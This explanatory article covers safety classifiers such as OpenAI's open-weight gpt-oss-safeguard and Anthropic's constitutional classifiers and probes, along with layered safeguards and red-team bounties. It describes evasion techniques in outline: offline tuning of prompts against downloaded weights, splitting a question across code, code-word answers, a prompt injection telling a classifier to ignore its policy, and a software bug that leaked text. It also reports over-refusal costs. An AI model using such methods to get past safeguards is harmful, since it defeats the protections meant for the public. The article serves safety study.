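# Publishing safety classifiers at frontier AI developers: the role of layered safeguards and red teams

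## What OpenAI published, and why it raised a security question

gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of safety classifiers that the AI company OpenAI released to the public on 29 October 2025. A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation as allowed or not allowed under a policy. Developers run such classifiers around a larger general-purpose model, the guarded model, to screen what users send to it and what it sends back. OpenAI has long protected its own products in this way, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a close relative of a classifier that the company uses itself. Within a week of the release, security researchers were disagreeing in the press about whether it would help attackers.

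The models come in two sizes, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company made both by further training its general-purpose open models, gpt-oss, on classification. It published them as a research preview under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. OpenAI had worked on the release for months with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organization that promotes open-source safety software. Specialists at the chat platform Discord and at two smaller companies, SafetyKit and Tomoro, helped test and improve early versions.

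Both models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers learned in training that determine how the models behave, and can then run, inspect and alter the models. The equipment needed is fairly modest. The larger model fits on a single H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

A company that offers a classifier only through an API, an interface to its own servers, can count queries, close the account of someone who seems to be probing for gaps, and replace the model when a gap turns up. OpenAI can do none of this for copies of gpt-oss-safeguard on other people's machines. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents this permanence as a virtue, describing the models as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back".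 OpenAI does not release every classifier this way. In November 2026 it introduced one that detects images of child sexual abuse and gave vetted organizations access through its API, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

### Classifying from a written policy

Older safety classifiers learn from examples. The developer writes a policy, labels thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under it, and trains a model on the labeled texts. The model is not given the policy itself, so it learns whatever features tend to separate the safe texts from the unsafe ones. The classifier is fast and cheap to run and can be very accurate, but changing the policy means retraining it, often with new labels. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, both published earlier, also come with fixed definitions of what is unsafe.

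gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input. The developer supplies a written policy and the content to classify, and the model generates a chain of reasoning about how the policy applies before it gives a label. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by giving a model labeling tasks and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

One of OpenAI's own illustrations is a video game forum that wants to sort posts about cheating. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts, so the forum might write something like this:

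- Instructions: label a post 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it does not, and name the rule that applies.
- Definitions: a cheat is software that gives a player an unfair advantage in matches against other people.
- Criteria: a post violates the policy if it (a) offers a cheat, (b) explains how to use one or (c) explains how to escape detection. A post is safe if it complains about cheaters, asks how to report them or discusses cheat codes in single-player games.
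- Examples: four to six short posts close to the line, each with its correct label.

Suppose a player writes that someone with an aimbot (a program that aims for the player) ruined last night's match, and asks where to report it. An older kind of classifier might well flag this post if most of its training examples containing "aimbot" were advertisements. If gpt-oss-safeguard works as intended, it matches the post to the safe criteria and returns 0. Another post offers "a little helper" that takes anyone to the top rank. The post also tells buyers how to keep the game's operators from noticing the helper. It never mentions cheating, but rules (a) and (c) apply, so the correct label is 1. If the forum later bans single-player cheat codes too, a moderator moves one phrase from the safe list to the list of violations, and nobody has to label new examples or retrain the model.

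Much depends on how the policy is written. OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule wins when two conflict, and to send unclear cases to a human reviewer. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000. The forum's staff can read the model's chain of reasoning to see why a post failed, but OpenAI warns in its *Technical Report* (2025) that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy.

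OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the new models are slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. They suit cases where the harm is new or changing, where the developer has few training examples, or where careful labeling matters more than speed.

gpt-oss-safeguard-120b also handles simple policies far better than intricate ones. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies and had models name every rule each conversation broke. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. That fell to 2.0% with about 29 rules, some of which made exceptions to others or tightened them. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 54.0% on the simpler policies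 and 35.3% on the more complex ones.

This test is much harder than the forum's yes-or-no question, and the policies with exceptions are more than twice as long as OpenAI recommends. When Zhang and colleagues gave the classifier one rule at a time, with the relevant context, its score on those policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. So the model's main trouble there was combining many rules, and a company that pastes in a long staff handbook should expect worse labels than one that splits its policy into short pieces.

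### Jailbreaks, layers and red teams

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a classifier adds a further obstacle. The attacker then needs a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the model without the classifier flagging either the prompt or the answer.

This arrangement is an example of layered safeguards, or defense in depth, in which a misuse attempt must get past all of several protections around one model. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that when one layer fails, the others can still prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff who can step in. Other developers do the same. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that developers were combining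 safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release.

Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* uses a common picture of layered safeguards, a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, but nothing gets through the stack unless the holes line up. If one prompt can get through several layers for the same reason, extra layers add less protection than their number suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* says that in 2025 tests, sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts.

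Developers use red teams to look for holes in their safeguards. A red team is a group of people, inside or outside the company, who have permission to attack a system. They try what a hostile user would try and report what worked, so that the developer can retrain a model, add a filter or tighten a policy. Some of these repairs are faster if the classifier is given its policy at the time of use. OpenAI cites this as an advantage of Safety Reasoner, whose policies it can change faster than it could retrain a classifier.

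### The question Fortune raised

In the Fortune magazine article *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, published on 5 November 2025, Nolan (2025) compared classifiers to security gates and publishing them to sharing the blueprints. The comparison raises the question of whether publishing a classifier makes it easier to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's own models.

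The release could plausibly weaken OpenAI's defenses. Someone who has the weights can use software to try hundreds of thousands of prompts against the classifier until some get through, and OpenAI sees none of these attempts. Some of the strings that defeat a model's safeguards look like nonsense, so a person would be unlikely to find them by hand. Nolan also noted that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on private ones, which researchers call transfer. If that holds for classifiers, the release could also weaken other AI developers' defenses.

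Vasilios Mavroudis, a principal research scientist at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told Fortune that publication could in theory help people bypass the safety systems on OpenAI's main models, but that the company probably considers this risk low. He said OpenAI has other safeguards, including teams of human security experts who continually test its models' guardrails to find weaknesses and ideally fix them.

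That is an outsider's account of what OpenAI probably thinks. OpenAI's representatives referred Fortune to the announcement and the technical report, and neither document contains an estimate of how much the release helps someone attacking ChatGPT. OpenAI did check whether the new models were dangerous in themselves, and concluded that its earlier worst-case assessment of gpt-oss still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training. It also ran jailbreak tests, but these covered people who use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, against OpenAI's advice, and try to get harmful text out of it. An attacker on ChatGPT would want the classifier to label a harmful request "safe", and OpenAI reported no test of how hard that is to achieve.

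### Risks to OpenAI and risks to adopters

The discussion in Fortune combined two risks that need separate answers, one of which is the risk to OpenAI's own models. For the release to hurt them, an attacker must first find a wording of a dangerous request that gpt-oss-safeguard labels as safe. The same wording must then get past Safety Reasoner, which applies policies that OpenAI has not published in full, as well as the other classifiers, and still draw a useful answer from the guarded model. The attacker must also use it before OpenAI's red teams discover the gap and the company closes it. Mavroudis grants that the first step may become easier but relies on the later ones remaining difficult.

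The more alike the published and private classifiers are, the more often a wording that fools the published one will also fool the private one. The two partners described this similarity differently. ROOST announced the release of "one of the core components of OpenAI's safety stack", while OpenAI called gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of an approach it had developed in Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's description is more careful, and its technical report lists the published and internal classifiers as separate models with different scores. An attacker who downloads the weights therefore has a model related to the private classifier, but how closely related is an open question.

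The other risk falls on companies that adopt gpt-oss-safeguard. They can download it from Hugging Face or choose it from a business catalog such as Microsoft's Foundry, where it is listed as *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Unless a company has retrained the model, it runs the same weights that an attacker can run at home, so it hardly matters whether attacks transfer between models. The attacker lacks the company's written policy, but sometimes that is public too. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026), OpenAI released ready-made policies for products that teenagers use. It said that they did not show the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards, so a company that copies them word for word exposes more of its own defenses than of OpenAI's.

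On the game forum, a cheat seller who guesses which classifier the moderators use can rewrite an advertisement offline until the classifier labels it 0. The seller can also try a prompt injection by adding a line to the post that tells the classifier to ignore its policy. When OpenAI tested a similar trick on the models in a chat setting, the smaller one resisted it only about half the time.

Most of Mavroudis's answer does not apply to these companies. He was describing red teams that test OpenAI's models, and a forum or a bank that wants the same scrutiny has to arrange its own. If OpenAI finds a flaw in the published weights, it can release a better version, but each adopter has to install it. OpenAI had given a related warning in its model card for gpt-oss, the underlying models, that developers and enterprises would in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the protections in its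 own products. Nolan described the danger for such companies as a false sense of security.

How much this matters depends on the product and on what the adopter would have used otherwise. A missed cheat advertisement is a nuisance to the forum, but a similar miss on a service for teenagers could do serious harm. Mavroudis pointed out that small companies might not be able to train such a model themselves. For them, a classifier that attackers can study for as long as they like may still be better than any filter they could build.

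## How classifiers are stacked around a frontier model

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to improve a method for producing a toxin. The person could be a poisoner or a researcher working on an antidote. OpenAI restricts this kind of help for ordinary users and enforces the restriction with several safeguards, starting with the model that would write the answer.

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, to refuse requests that its policies prohibit. The training includes jailbreaks so that Astra learns to refuse disguised requests too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology with no classifiers running, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. Automated attackers had written the prompts to get past GPT models, so Sol's score is weak evidence of how it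 behaves in ordinary use. About one prompt in 37 still succeeded against Astra, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

### OpenAI's topic filter and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI scans the messages in every conversation in two tiers. A fast topical classifier first determines whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The toxin question is about biology whoever asks it, so the system passes the exchange to a slower reasoning model, which decides where the answer falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high risk. OpenAI describes the reasoning model as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", so the classifier OpenAI published in 2025 resembles the second tier of Astra's protection.

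The two tiers save money, but they are safe only if the topical classifier is very sensitive. The reasoning model reviews only the messages that the topical classifier flags, so it can clear an innocent message but can't catch a dangerous one that the classifier missed. For this reason, OpenAI puts small classifiers with high recall, meaning they catch nearly all relevant content, in front of its internal Safety Reasoner in areas such as biology and self-harm.

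Safety Reasoner uses a lot of compute even with this filter in front of it. By October 2025, safety reasoning had taken up as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in real use. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets an answer without waiting and OpenAI can step in afterwards. A late check can still interrupt someone who needs help with many steps of a project, but it does much less about a single harmful answer that the user has already read.

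A newer layer, the activation classifier, works while the model is still writing. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with the two larger GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and kept them for Astra. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it produces each piece of text. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, then either resumes or blocks it. OpenAI applies this layer to higher-risk uses and trains the classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard therefore can't use it to practice evading this layer, which depends on the activations of the guarded model itself.

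OpenAI tested the two-tier system for GPT-5.6 on a deliberately difficult set of examples, including conversations its investigators had picked out and borderline cases from real traffic. The system caught 94.8% of the biology examples it should have caught and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The miss rate in ordinary traffic may be quite different, but an attacker would also look for difficult cases.

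Astra has another monitor, which looks for signs that the model is doing something its user did not ask for, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company runs this monitor whenever outside users have Astra work with tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and it can pause a task. It could miss the toxin question, since a model that answers the question is doing what the user asked.

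### Anthropic's constitution and the score that stops an answer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more detail about how its classifiers work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a constitution, a list of rules for which content to allow and which to block. In the paper's chemical weapons example, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while blocked content includes ways to acquire restricted chemicals, purify them and scale up their production.

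The researchers used the constitution to produce training data. They had a language model without safety training write both permitted and prohibited requests, along with harmless and harmful answers. They multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent new attacks. They added ordinary harmless text so the classifiers would learn not to flag it. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples without labeling thousands of texts by hand, but unlike a user of gpt-oss-safeguard, it still has to retrain the classifiers.

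Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it, giving a new score after every token. The score predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful. Each training answer has one label, harmful or harmless, which the classifier has to predict after every token. Training penalizes every wrong prediction, so the classifier learns to raise its score as soon as the text indicates that the answer will be harmful.

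This is why the system can stop an answer midway. An answer to the toxin question might score 0.05 during general background, 0.3 when it turns to equipment and 0.85 as it begins a working procedure. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would cut the answer off there, before the user receives the procedure. A system that checked only finished answers would have to make the user wait for the whole text or show the harmful part before checking it.

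Once a classifier stops an answer, the stop is final, even if later text would have lowered the score. Training therefore gradually replaces the score at each token with the highest score so far, so one false alarm early in a harmless answer counts as an error for the rest of that answer, which a real user would lose.

The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. Anthropic used this version in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The researchers then added many more harmless categories to the constitution, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. On 5,000 real conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude.

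Those often-quoted figures come from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the first version's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 14% with Claude's safety training alone to 2% with an input classifier, and to 0.5% with both classifiers.

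### Judging the prompt and the answer together

The 2025 design judged the prompt and the answer separately, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and ask the model to put them together. An attacker can also tell the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients.

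Suppose the person with the toxin question does both. The input classifier receives what looks like a request to analyze a program. The output classifier doesn't receive the instruction that explains the code, so the response looks like advice about flavorings. Each text might pass by itself, although anyone who read them together would see what was going on.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. It checks the prompt on arrival, then checks the growing answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. The scattered question often becomes recognizable once the model begins to reassemble it in the answer. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. But it was larger than the classifier that had previously checked the answers, so the new arrangement cost about 50% more to run.

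The disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this general kind to questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker might therefore get past the classifiers and still receive a bad answer. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

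### Probes and cascades

To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier sees all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that uses more compute. A flag from the first classifier only leads to a closer look, so its false alarm rate can be much higher than that of a classifier that refuses requests directly. The first classifier escalated about 10% of traffic.

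The screening classifier used about a third as much compute as the second classifier, which examined one exchange in ten more closely. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute each time it runs, the average exchange takes about 0.33 units for screening and 0.10 for the closer look. Screening therefore accounts for about 77% of the 0.43-unit total. Reducing the compute used for the closer look could not save much more, so the researchers needed a way to screen with less compute.

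The researchers used a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. Claude already computes these numbers to write its answer. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computation. The researchers estimated that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

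Training a probe to score unfinished text took some care because two conversations can begin with the same harmless paragraph and then diverge, one toward a weapon and the other toward a chemistry exam. Each conversation has a single label, so ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm for the shared paragraph. The researchers instead gave the most weight in training to the points in the text where the probe's harm score is highest. The probe can then give the opening paragraph a low score without penalty, but training still heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single odd word does not trigger a flag.

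In the final system the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores are logits, a scale on which 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, positive numbers to a higher probability and negative numbers to a lower one. A student's question about a pathogen might score 2 on the probe (about 88%) and −3 on the classifier (about 5%), for a final score of 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. If it had scored 4 on the classifier (about 98%), the final score would have been 2.90, or about 95%. Whether 44% is enough for a refusal depends on the threshold, which a developer can set according to how many refusals it will accept on ordinary traffic.

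The closer look is useful because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers did.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service for measurement. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the rest needed only the probe. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. Some of these might be real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless exchanges flagged could be lower.

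The table compares the four systems the researchers built. The compute column shows how much compute each set of classifiers uses, as a percentage of what the old design used.

| System | What checks an exchange | Compute compared with the old design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
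| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | A probe, then a separate classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The old design in the table is a rebuilt version with its own thresholds, so its refusal rate of 0.073% is well below the 0.38 points from 2025. The new architecture therefore does not explain the whole drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Part of the saving from the two-stage cascade came from newer classifier models and more efficient software. The saving from the last step, putting the probe in front, is easier to attribute. The separate classifier then uses about 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade, which is the eightfold saving that the researchers report.

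The final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running Claude, assuming the old design still added about 23.7%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers and the models they guard had both changed. Still, a developer can afford to check all of its traffic at anything near that cost.

In the first, low-compute stage of screening, OpenAI's classifier flags conversations by topic, so it should escalate a question from someone researching an antidote as well as one from a poisoner. Anthropic's probe flags signs of harm, so most harmless biology should pass without closer review. An attacker has to hide the topic to avoid escalation at OpenAI. Making the conversation look harmless would be enough at Anthropic, but the attacker has to fool a probe that uses Claude's activations and that nobody outside the company can run.

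### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to refuse the request or cut off the answer. This also blocks people with legitimate questions, so both companies now offer a weaker model as an alternative. Harmless users should still get a useful answer, while malicious ones get help from a model that knows less. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It therefore lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

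Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, the system automatically sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's help pages, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Users can turn off automatic switching for Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again.

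Software developers who use Claude through the API get more information. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the API labels a classifier's block and the model's own refusal the same way, but another field identifies the classifier that blocked the request. This helps developers find out why a harmless request failed, though it could also help attackers work out which safeguard to study.

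A refusal rate across all traffic can be low even when the rate among scientists is high, so it is a poor measure of how classifiers affect a biologist's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards intentionally broad, so these scores are not direct evidence about the system with the 0.05% rate.

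Flags also accumulate on an account. When an account passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may review it more closely with automated tools and, in some cases, human staff. It can then add monitoring, block more kinds of requests, or suspend or ban the user. For accounts it considers higher risk, it can also switch Astra to a stricter setting in which the model itself refuses a wider range of requests. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other users.

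OpenAI relies heavily on these measures. It is less concerned about a single answer slipping past one layer because it believes someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help and would run into refusals and bans along the way. This seems reasonable for an attacker who has to learn by trial and error on ChatGPT, but one who has already practiced on a downloaded classifier may set off fewer flags.

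The last protection limits who can use the riskiest capabilities. OpenAI vets organizations and individuals who do defensive security work and gives them looser restrictions through an access level called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that demonstrates a security flaw) under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate test of advanced cybersecurity requests, it completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, so some restrictions still apply to vetted users.

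The 2.4% figure also gives an idea of how much legitimate work the standard safeguards block, since defenders write such exploits to find out which flaws need urgent repair. Before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would "create more friction than we ultimately intend". Vetted defenders face less of that friction, but vetting also makes their accounts worth stealing. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it plans for and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

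## How red teams find and repair weaknesses

Refusals, classifiers and account bans stop attackers directly, while a red team protects the public only through the repairs that follow from its findings. OpenAI nonetheless lists continued testing among the layered safeguards for GPT-5.6, and Mavroudis cited it when he explained to Fortune why OpenAI might consider the risk of publishing a classifier low. The value of red-team testing depends on whether testers find the weaknesses a real attacker would find and whether the repairs withstand the next attempt.

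### From target questions to a repair

Anthropic gives its testers eight or ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asks for one method of attack that works on all of them. Such a method is called a universal jailbreak, and Sharma and colleagues consider it the greatest concern in this field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps, can't check whether the answers are right and needs more detail than general knowledge provides. A jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to this person, but one that works on nearly all of them in effect removes the safeguards.

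Testers attack the system and submit the answers they obtain. Deciding which answers count as successful attacks is difficult because a jailbroken model may produce text that sounds dangerous but is vague or wrong. Anthropic compares each answer with what a model without safety training writes when asked the same question directly. A language model turns several of these unguarded answers into a rubric, a list of key points that a useful answer would contain. Another language model then counts how many of those points appear in the tester's answer.

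Suppose the toxin question has a rubric of 12 points and unguarded answers cover 10 of them on average. An answer that covers five points has half the detail of an unguarded answer, which is the threshold Anthropic uses for paying testers. A stricter threshold requires 10 points, the same level of detail as an unguarded answer. The choice of threshold greatly affects the results because a jailbreak can pass the first and fail the second.

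Next, the company's staff try to reproduce the attack, which is why OpenAI asks outside testers for the full record of it. The repair depends on what failed. If a classifier misclassified a disguised request, the developer can train it on examples of the disguise. If the classifier never received the information it needed, more training won't help much and the developer has to change the system, as Anthropic did when it began to classify prompts and answers together.

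After the repair, the staff test again. The original attack and close variations of it should fail, while harmless requests should still get through. A classifier can look much stronger just by refusing more, so Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse about 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. To measure how well their probes caught recorded attacks, they used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts they had kept out of the training data. Otherwise a classifier might score well by learning particular testers' habits.

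OpenAI published figures for one full cycle of finding and repairing a weakness before the general release of GPT-5.6. An automated search produced a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI tested on CyberGym, a benchmark of software security tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards blocking, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. That is good evidence that the repair worked, though OpenAI measured it on an attack it already knew.

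### Who does the testing

A company's internal testers can use information that customers can't see. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming of Astra used the model's private chain of thought and the exact safeguard policies, which help testers understand why an attack failed and what to try next. According to OpenAI, previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to exploit known software flaws. The search for new methods did turn up more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI also runs a rapid-response program that investigates new findings around the clock.

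OpenAI's account of this testing gives the computing time but not the number of staff or their hours. Anthropic's 2026 paper credits two of its authors with red-teaming the classifiers but doesn't give their hours. The detailed figures on human testing at the two companies so far come mostly from outside programs. This leaves a gap in the evidence for Mavroudis's answer, since he was describing teams of experts who continually test OpenAI's models.

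Outside red teamers may work for a bounty or under contract. A bounty pays for results and attracts many people who work in different ways. Contracted firms are fewer, but they can return for successive launches and build on what they know about the safeguards. Four private firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI let the firms read its safety classifier's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels as they attacked. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can see that model's reasoning and labels in much the same way.

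Government institutes do similar work and bring knowledge of national security that a company may lack. The two most involved are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Their work with Anthropic is voluntary, and the company decides how much of its system they can see.

Automated attackers are programs, often language models themselves, that generate attacks, observe the results and adjust. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on them for GPT-5.6, measured in hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip, which is about 80 years of work for one such chip. The 200,000 GPU-hours it reported for one part of the work on Astra aren't comparable, because they count only the computation of the model under attack. OpenAI also had a separate automated attacker write half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests, to check that Astra had learned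 more than the style of the attackers used in its training.

Automation lets a developer repeat tests with little effort after every change. Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that a team relying only on synthetic tests can overfit its classifiers to a limited set of cases, and they conclude that periodic human red-teaming is still necessary. In practice, human and automated testing overlap. The firms that test for OpenAI combine experts with automated tools, and some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to help write their attacks.

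### Anthropic's first bounty

The most detailed account of human red-teaming at Anthropic covers the prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. The researchers estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

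Participants received ten questions and a description of the system's architecture. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the model to answer with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For most of the program, a participant could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. An ordinary attacker would not get this feedback and might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

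The researchers estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with self-reported hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including nearly $3,000 for answering surveys. That comes to about $20 per estimated hour, although the chance of a much larger reward presumably motivated some participants.

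None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, but only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have made the system look considerably stronger or weaker.

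Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points through volume. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the system was safer than the scores imply, but the rubric also measured real danger poorly. They acknowledge that it did not reliably separate harmless knowledge from information someone could act on.

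One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this. Cunningham and colleagues later described infrastructure bugs as a recurring source of effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. A developer who tests a classifier only on stored prompts would miss this kind of failure.

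The study's main weakness is that the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, since a system this strict will block many attacks along with harmless requests. The improved 2025 version did well on a sample of the bounty prompts, but the researchers caution that participants wrote those prompts to attack the prototype, not the new version.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success would help someone building a weapon. Because the best participant succeeded on six of ten questions, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps and the attacker needs a detailed answer at every one, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets one try at each. A real attacker could try again, and a method that works at one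 step may well work at the next. The researchers call their model illustrative, and it is not an estimate of real risk.

### Whether the newer systems are stronger

The 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues gives better evidence about classifiers that are practical for a company to use. They tested four systems in a similar bounty with eight questions and a maximum reward of between $25,000 and $35,000. They counted a high-risk weakness whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is a lower bar than a universal jailbreak, which must get answers to all eight.

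The systems received very different amounts of testing, so the researchers compared weaknesses per query. The table gives their rates per 100,000 queries and adds intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk weaknesses | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
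| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

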